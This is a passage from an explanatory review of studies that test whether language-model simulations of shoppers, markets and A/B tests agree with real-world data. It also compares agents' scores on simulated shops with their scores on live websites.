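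Demand estimates from records are better than a designer's guess, but they are most reliable near the prices the real shop charged. If an agent doubles the price of soup and Dominick's never did, the simulation has to extrapolate. Other parts of the simulated store have less evidence behind them. For example, the news reports are adapted from real articles, but hidden settings determine how each one affects sales or supply. Zhang and colleagues describe RetailBench as a stress test for agents and say that nobody should use it to forecast a real store's finances. Failure in RetailBench is a good reason not to let a model run a supermarket, but the model's final balance is a poor guide to what it would earn in a real one.

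### A simulated market and 6,826 real trades

A more demanding check compares several patterns in a simulation with the records of one real market. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (Sashihara, Fujita and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which organisations buy and sell datasets. Each buyer has a goal, such as predicting basketball results, and at every step can plan, search, buy, analyse, wait or leave. Over 40 steps, the market grew from 15 participants to more than 2,000 and produced 3,014 trades. The researchers compared the simulation with 6,826 trades on Ocean Protocol, a real data marketplace.

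| Measure | Simulation | Ocean Protocol | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases per dataset (power-law exponent) | 2.58 | 2.30 | Good |
| Purchases per buyer (power-law exponent) | 11.84 | 1.06 | Poor |
| Repeat purchases of the same dataset | Very rare | Common | Poor |
| Links between buyers and sellers (power-law exponent) | 2.26 | 2.08 | Good |
| Persistence of trading volume (autocorrelation) | 0.939 | 0.516 | Too high |

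In a power law, the exponent determines how quickly large values become rare. With an exponent of 2.30, datasets with 20 purchases are about a fifth as common as those with 10. With 2.58, they are about a sixth as common, so the simulation is close to reality. For buyers it is nowhere near. On Ocean Protocol, an exponent of 1.06 means that doubling the number of purchases only halves the number of such buyers, and some made more than 500. No simulated buyer made more than ten. (Sashihara and colleagues note that a power law doesn't even describe the simulated buyers properly.)

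The two good results are less independent than they look. In the simulation, 365 sellers sold something and 401 datasets found a buyer, so most of these sellers sold only one of their datasets. Their number of links is therefore nearly the same as the number of purchases of that dataset. For example, the most popular dataset had 192 purchases, and its owner had 192 links.

The concentration of demand may also be partly due to the prompts. For about half of the buyers who joined later, the software generated a goal from a prompt that listed the bestselling datasets. Repeating the comparison without this list would show how much of the match depends on it.

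### Right on average, wrong about individuals

A simulation can match total spending and still be wrong about how individual households behave. Suppose unemployment rises, and in reality a tenth of households lose their income and cut their spending by 30 per cent, while the rest spend as before. A model in which every household cuts its spending by 3 per cent produces the same total. A government that used this model to compare a payment to the unemployed with a tax cut for everyone could easily choose the wrong policy.

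*EconAgent* (2023), a simulated economy of language-model workers and consumers, reproduced the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be lower when unemployment is higher. To find out why its agents spent less in bad times, the researchers picked one at random, gave the model that agent's conversations from the year with the highest unemployment, and examined its replies. But a model can give a sensible explanation that had no part in its decision, like the earlier pricing agents that wrote about retaliation but never retaliated. Changing one piece of information in an agent's prompt and checking whether its spending changes would give better evidence.

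*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT models' answers with those of individual people. It gave the models the characteristics of respondents to the Bank of England's survey of inflation attitudes around the inflation peak of late 2022, then asked the models the survey's questions. The match between each person's answers and the model's was "rather weak and partially unstable".

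Research on willingness to pay, the most someone would pay for a product or feature, also has mixed results. Willingness to pay can be estimated from the weights behind a model's choices, as with position in the mock store. If a sea view adds 0.6 to a hotel room's utility and each extra dollar subtracts 0.02, the view is worth $30.

*Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) found that estimates from language models were comparable to those from human studies. Training the model further on human survey data improved the estimates, but not for new kinds of product or customer. This limitation matters because a company has the most reason to simulate customers when it has no data on them.

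*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) is less favourable. It asked models to choose between travel options on a user's behalf. The larger models gave meaningful estimates but generally valued features more highly than people do, especially when the choices included expensive options or the prompt described a business traveller. If that hotel guest would really pay only $20 for the view, a hotel using the simulation to set its prices could overcharge, and a travel assistant with the same bias could spend $28 of the guest's money on it.

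How well simulated and human data agree also depends on how researchers set up the simulation. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, shows that just a few defensible choices can change the agreement dramatically. Somebody who tries 20 combinations of model, prompt and scoring method and publishes the best one will overstate how closely the method matches human data. To avoid this, researchers can choose the set-up using one dataset and report how well it does on another.

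### How much a matched pattern proves

Demand that falls with price is weak evidence about how a simulation works, because many mechanisms produce it. For example, shoppers who each split $100 at random between coffee and tea spend $50 on coffee on average, which buys ten packs at $5 or five packs at $10. Their elasticity is exactly 1, although they pay no attention to prices. Such shoppers make a useful control, like the random traders in the double auction.

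Language models add a difficulty that older simulations didn't have, because their training data may describe the pattern being checked. Introductory economics textbooks explain that demand falls as prices rise, and the Phillips curve is nearly as familiar. A model could follow such a rule without representing how people shop, and its simulated customers might then behave oddly in situations the textbooks don't cover. A retailer can reduce this risk by checking the simulation against a pattern from its own unpublished records, preferably one its staff would not have guessed.

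But a model may not reproduce a pattern even when its training data describes it. Research finds that real investors tend to buy more of a stock that suddenly gets a lot of attention. In Garcia (2026), attention reduced simulated investors' purchases by 45 per cent, so anyone using them to study a speculative craze would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

The same result would not count against an AI agent that invests for a client, since the client may well prefer an agent that ignores the craze. Human patterns are the right standard only for a model that simulates people. A shopping assistant that refused to order men's boots for a woman would match RetailSim's gender pattern, but it would not be doing what she asked.

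Failing a check can be more informative than passing one. Suppose a tester thinks a simulation is as likely to be good as bad, that a good one would pass 95 per cent of the time, and that a bad one would pass 80 per cent of the time because the pattern is easy to produce. A pass raises the probability that the simulation is good only from 50 to 54 per cent (0.95 / 1.75), while a failure lowers it to 20 per cent (0.05 / 0.25). Easy checks are worth running early because they take little effort and eliminate some bad simulations. A check that a bad simulation would pass only 20 per cent of the time is far more useful, because a pass would raise the probability to 83 per cent. Matching an elasticity to within a tenth is closer to this harder kind of check than matching its sign is.

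Designers can also learn from a failure what to repair. Sashihara and colleagues traced theirs to particular features of the simulation. Buyers could take only one action per step and spent many steps planning and searching, so nobody could buy hundreds of datasets in 40 steps. Trading was too persistent because busy periods attracted new buyers, who typically made their first purchase at least three steps later. Repeat purchases were rare, probably because buyers didn't consider how often a dataset was updated.

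To fix the last problem, the researchers suggest improving the prompt so that buyers can plan regular subscriptions. That would probably increase repeat purchases, but a match with real data would no longer be evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the buyers would have been told to produce the pattern, as with price sensitivity in RetailSim. The researchers would need to check the new version against a pattern they had not used to fix it, such as how long real buyers wait between purchases. Even a simulation that passed this check might not predict the result of a real A/B test, because the effect of a new page or price can differ from anything in past data.

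## Checking whether simulated results predict real ones

An A/B test randomly shows each user one of two versions of a page, price or banner, so the difference in sales or clicks between the two groups estimates the effect of the change. A simulation that predicted these results could save a shop weeks of testing. RetailSim reproduced the rule that demand falls as prices rise, but a shop needs to know how one change will affect its own sales.

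A simulation can match overall sales closely and still get the effect of a change wrong. Suppose 5.0 per cent of visitors buy from the old page and 5.2 per cent from the new one. A simulation that gives 5.1 per cent for both is off by only a tenth of a point each time, but it shows no difference between the pages. If the simulation is run before the change is made, nobody can adjust the prompts to fit the real result.

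*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind on one of Asia's largest shopping platforms. The researchers ran two versions of the platform's product-ranking system on simulated shoppers and compared the difference in clicks with the result of a real A/B test. Customer-R1, a method for training a model to imitate shoppers, had the second-smallest error in click rate of nine simulators in single shopping sessions, but it reproduced only 19 per cent of the effect of changing the ranking system. The researchers' own method reproduced 71 per cent, while the general-purpose models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna overestimated the effect, at 158 and 215 per cent. All these figures come from one A/B test, so a different change might put the simulators in a different order.

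### A simulated trial of past marketing tests

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) used 67 past comparisons between marketing designs at a large online shop. Their method, which they call a simulated randomised controlled trial, gives a language model a customer profile, a version of the page and a decision to make. In their example, the customer is a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics. The current banner offers free shipping on orders over $25, and the new one offers members 20 per cent off. The model predicts whether the customer clicks.

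Each trial had 1,000 simulated customers. Each of them copied the profile of a real person who had taken part in the original test, and each saw both versions. The average difference in clicks was the predicted effect. Hut and Masoero split its error into two parts:

Predicted effect − true effect = (A − true effect) + (predicted effect − A)

A is the effect the model would predict if it simulated every customer in the original test. The first bracket is the approximation error. It arises because the model doesn't respond as the customers do, or because the profiles leave out something important, such as what people came to buy. The second bracket is the subsampling error, which comes from simulating only some of the customers.

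Suppose a new banner raises clicks by 0.2 percentage points. The model would predict an increase of 1.0 points if it simulated every customer, but a sample of 1,000 gives 1.3. The total error is 1.1 points, of which 0.8 is approximation error and 0.3 is subsampling error. Simulating four times as many customers typically halves the subsampling error but doesn't reduce the approximation error, so even with a million simulated customers, the estimate would still be about 0.8 points too high.

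Showing both versions to the same simulated customer also reduces the subsampling error. It cut the standard error by a factor of 2.4, about as much as using six times as many customers would.

### Direction, ranking and size

The simulation predicted the direction of the measured effect in 70 per cent of the comparisons, or about 47 of 67. Always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57 per cent, or about 38. The simulation leaned towards predicting improvements, which raised its score without using any information about the individual designs.

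The real results are noisy too. Hut and Masoero estimate that if the shop had repeated each test, the two results would have agreed on direction only 69 per cent of the time. So even a forecaster who always knew the true direction would match the measured one at most about 81 per cent of the time. That leaves a narrow range between a useless forecast and a perfect one, and with a standard error of 6 points, 67 comparisons are too few to tell where in that range the simulation falls.

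Two versions of the paper interpret the same figures differently. In the one published at COLM, a conference on language models, Hut and Masoero write that the simulation captures a directional signal. The other version includes the comparisons above and concludes that the agreement is not clear evidence of such a signal. The more cautious reading is better, because when the researchers sorted the results into changes to launch, harmful changes and inconclusive ones, the simulation agreed with the real test 41 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

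The paper reports no measure of how well the simulation ranked the 67 changes from best to worst. The simulation's predicted effects were much too large, with an average error several times the size of the typical real effect.

They had more success in correcting the size. They first simulated the period before each experiment, for which they already had the customers' real clicks, and fitted a curve that turned the model's inflated click rates into realistic ones. Then they applied the same curve to the simulated experiment. Across 16 experiments, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77 after allowing for noise in the real results, so the typical error shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

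But the curve captures how often people click, not which banner they prefer. It shrinks the predicted differences and will rarely reverse one, so it gives little help in picking the winner. Because most of the real effects were small, predicting no effect for every test might have estimated their size about as accurately, but Hut and Masoero don't make that comparison. Their method also relied on knowing who had taken part in each test, which a shop can't know beforehand.

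### Errors that more simulated customers don't remove

Li, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *SimGym*, report better results from the e-commerce company Shopify. They studied 50 shops that had tested a new visual design. Simulated shoppers, with profiles based on each shop's past traffic, browsed both versions in a real browser. The simulation correctly predicted whether shoppers would add products to their baskets more or less often in 77 per cent of shops (95 per cent interval 66 to 87). Predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.55.

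The correlation is stronger evidence than the 77 per cent, because a constant bias towards predicting improvements can't produce it. It is also some evidence about ranking, although it leaves about 70 per cent of the variation between shops unexplained. Li and colleagues chose busy shops with substantial design changes, and excluded those where prices or promotions had changed at the same time. Smaller changes would probably be harder to predict.

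The SimGym results also show that adding simulated shoppers helps only up to a point. In one run, accuracy on direction rose from 67 per cent with 50 shoppers per shop to 73 per cent with 300, then hardly changed up to 700. Better information about the shoppers mattered far more. Removing the behavioural profiles and leaving only the shopping goals reduced accuracy to 44 per cent and the correlation to 0.02.

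Simulated judges also tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), the company Squoosh had Gemini 3 Flash predict the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots. Its predictions agreed with the results at a Cohen's kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.88, but with the real results at only about 0.2. A panel of 16 votes was therefore only about as informative as two independent votes. Fifteen human experts scored no better than chance, so a model's poor forecast may be no worse than the one a shop already gets from its staff.

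### What the prompt leaves unstated

An experimenter can reduce one kind of approximation error by rewriting the prompt. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) argue that changing one detail in a prompt also changes what the model assumes about everything left unstated. They tested 40 supermarket products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. When they raised a product's price and asked GPT-4o mini to fill in missing details, it also gave higher prices for a competing product and for the shopper's last purchase.

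The model's guesses are reasonable for ordinary shops, where an expensive product often sits beside other expensive ones. But in a real experiment, random assignment keeps conditions like these equal between the groups. Gui and Toubia also surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States, whose willingness to buy fell as the price rose. The model's simulated purchases rose at first and then fell as the price increased, even when the price of zero was excluded.

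Suppose a shop sells coffee for $10, a rival brand costs the same, and half of all shoppers buy the shop's coffee. That share falls by 5 percentage points for every dollar the shop charges above the rival's price. The shop simulates a price of $12 without mentioning the rival, and the model generates results as if the rival now cost $11.50.

| Situation | Price gap | Share who buy | Revenue per 100 shoppers |
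|---|---|---|---|
| Both coffees at $10 | $0 | 50% | $500 |
| Shop charges $12, rival really stays at $10 | $2 | 40% | $480 |
| Shop charges $12, model assumes rival at $11.50 | $0.50 | 47.5% | $570 |

In the simulation, the price rise increases revenue by 14 per cent, but in the real shop the same rise would reduce revenue by 4 per cent. The model could produce this error even if it described shoppers' reaction to the price gap perfectly.

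Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous question. "The coffee costs $12. Do you buy it?" can be read as a question about what shoppers would do if the shop set the price at $12 and changed nothing else, or about what they do wherever coffee happens to cost $12. The two readings have different correct answers, so a better model can't solve the problem unless the prompt changes. Details other than price can create the same ambiguity. For example, a banner offering members 20 per cent off might lead a model to answer as if the customer were a member.

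Adding details to the prompt can make the simulation more accurate, but it can also introduce errors. Demographic information improved the simulated demand without fully correcting it. When the prompt gave a fixed price for a competitor to Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price, and mentioning it in the prompt gave it too much importance. In another test, adding personal characteristics reduced the error at first and then increased it.

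Gui and Toubia recommend explaining the experiment to the model instead. They tell it that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1 and more than 60 per cent. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the survey answers for some kinds of product and tested it on others. The table gives the average gap between the simulated and human purchase rates, in percentage points.

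| Training | Ordinary prompt in the test | Prompt that explains the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Survey answers, ordinary prompts | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Survey answers, prompts that explain the experiment | 13.0 | 11.3 |

Explaining the experiment takes almost no effort, but here the human data made a much bigger difference. A gap of 11 points is still too large for many pricing decisions. The comparison was also with a survey, so even the best version predicts what people say they would buy, not necessarily what they actually buy.

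### When a weak forecast is still useful

A shop with many ideas may not need an accurate forecast of each one if it can use the simulation to choose which to test first. Suppose it has 1,000 possible changes and 10 per cent of them would help. The simulation flags 70 per cent of the helpful changes and 20 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that help | 70 | 30 | 100 |
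| Changes that don't | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Only 28 per cent of the flagged changes (70 of 250) help, so launching all of them without further tests would be a mistake. But if the shop has time for 100 live tests, it will find about 28 changes that help if it tests flagged ones, compared with about 10 if it picks changes at random.

Whether to screen changes by simulation depends on the cost of a live test. Suppose each helpful change is worth $10,000, a live test always identifies it, and the simulation costs nothing. Skipping the 750 unflagged changes loses 30 helpful ones, worth $300,000, or $400 for each test avoided. If a live test costs less than $400, the shop should test everything. If it costs between $400 and $2,800, the shop should test only the flagged changes. Above $2,800, even those aren't worth testing, because only 28 per cent of them are helpful,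 which makes each worth $2,800 on average.

Overall accuracy would be a poor guide to this decision. The simulation is correct for 79 per cent of the changes, while a rule that flags nothing is correct for 90 per cent but finds no improvements. The shop needs separate figures for how often the simulation flags changes that help and how often it flags changes that don't. It also has to test a few unflagged changes live to learn how many helpful ones it is rejecting. Hut and Masoero warn that screening may remove changes that benefit customers whom the model represents badly, which these tests could also reveal if the unflagged changes are chosen at random.

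In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested 29 configurations of customer-service agents for the digital bank Nubank in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose one built on an open model and improved its prompt. In a live A/B test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human help rose by 8.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 8.0 to 9.7), with no significant change in satisfaction. The simulation thus helped find a real improvement, but the paper doesn't report live results for the rejected configurations, so we can't tell whether one of them would have done better.

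### From test shops to live shops

The most direct check for an agent that will do the shopping itself is to run it both in the test shop and on real sites. *WebShop* (2022), an early simulated shop, did this by giving 100 of its test requests to its agents on Amazon and eBay without further training. It also asked people to find the products. The table shows how often each got everything right.

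| Buyer | WebShop (%) | Amazon (%) | eBay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: search for the request and buy the first result | 10 | 19 | 7 |
| Agent trained to imitate people | 29 | 27 | 21 |
| The same agent after further training by trial and error | 29 | 25 | 21 |
| People | 50 (experts 60) | 65 | 40 |

The simulated WebShop results correctly predicted that the trained agents would beat the rule on Amazon and that people would beat the agents. They predicted the size of the gaps less reliably. The imitating agent led the rule by 19 points in WebShop but by only 8 on Amazon, probably because Amazon's better search engine helped the rule. These agents used small models that are now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

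For a closer comparison, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ShopGym*, built copies of three live shops with real product data but invented names and contact details. They ran GPT-5 on matching tasks in the live shops and the copies.

| Task | Success on live shops (%) | Success on copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Find an exact product | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Find a substitute | 88.9 | 93.3 |
| Browse a collection | 80.0 | 77.8 |
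| Use filters | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| Complete a multi-step task | 60.4 | 55.6 |
| Look up the returns policy | 44.4 | 66.7 |
| Look up the shipping policy | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| All tasks | 72.7 | 72.4 |

The overall rates are almost identical partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The copies made the agent look better at finding shop policies, probably because their policy pages were shorter, and worse at multi-step tasks. In 26.8 per cent of matched runs, the agent succeeded on one site and failed on the other, so about half of the runs that failed on the live shops succeeded on the copies.

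Some of this disagreement would have occurred even if the sites had been identical. If every run had a 72.5 per cent chance of success, two runs on the same site would disagree 40 per cent of the time (2 × 0.725 × 0.275). Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the expected disagreement is lower, and running each task twice on the live shop would show how much lower. The copies therefore seem good enough to estimate an average success rate, but a single failure on a copy is weak evidence that the agent will fail that task on the live site.

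*WebChoreArena* (2025), which covers a broader range of tedious web tasks, tested three models on its simulated sites and on 70 tasks on real ones. GPT-5 scored 48.3 per cent in simulation and 31.4 per cent on real sites, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8 and 24.3, and GPT-4o scored 3.4 and 5.7. The models ranked in the same order on both, but a developer who relied on the simulated score would have overestimated GPT-5's success rate on real sites by about half. GPT-5's lead over Gemini on the real sites was five tasks, which could easily be chance.

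An agent can score lower on live sites because they block it, as many real sites did in *WebChoreArena*. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that live failures reflect both the agent's limits and the site's restrictions. A household needs the live score, since a blocked agent still leaves it without groceries. A developer also needs to know why the agent failed, because further training won't get it past a site that blocks it.

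*Fara-1.5* (2026), which presents a family of models that operate computers, reports that training on synthetic copies of four sites raised success on the live versions from 73.4 to 83.4 per cent. The copies must therefore share useful features with the real sites, but the result doesn't show that scores on the copies predict scores on the real sites.

### Benchmark rank and results in use

These studies count tasks completed on real websites, but they don't measure whether customers keep their purchases. No published study appears to compare buying agents' ranks on a shopping benchmark with their wrong deliveries, returns or overspending in real use. Kim and colleagues proposed comparing simulated rankings with real market shares, but that also seems to be untested. Even Project Deal, which involved real belongings, compared models mostly through trades that nobody carried out. Patel and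 colleagues propose ranking benchmarks by how well they predict results elsewhere, but acknowledge that they have not yet tested this.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of agent. Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an earlier Nubank agent that customers had already used. An automated judge scored both sets, and the two sets of scores agreed on which version was better in five of the six pairs. A random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. With a simpler simulator, in which a language model played the customer without the structured planning, the best version came last. Agreement with production therefore depends on the simulator, and four versions are too few to establish it even for the better one.

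*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared users' ratings of programming agents with results on seven benchmarks. When the agent's model changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, changes in ratings correlated moderately and positively with changes in benchmark scores across task types. The researchers conclude that a higher benchmark score doesn't always mean a better experience for users.

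Few comparisons of simulated and real results exist, partly because few teams have both kinds of data. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75 per cent of the teams in its case studies used no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. A platform that offers several buying agents could collect both by running all the agents on one benchmark, assigning them at random to customers who agree to take part, and recording returns and refunds for a few months. It would need to publish the benchmark scores before the trial, so that nobody could later choose a benchmark because it matched the trial results.
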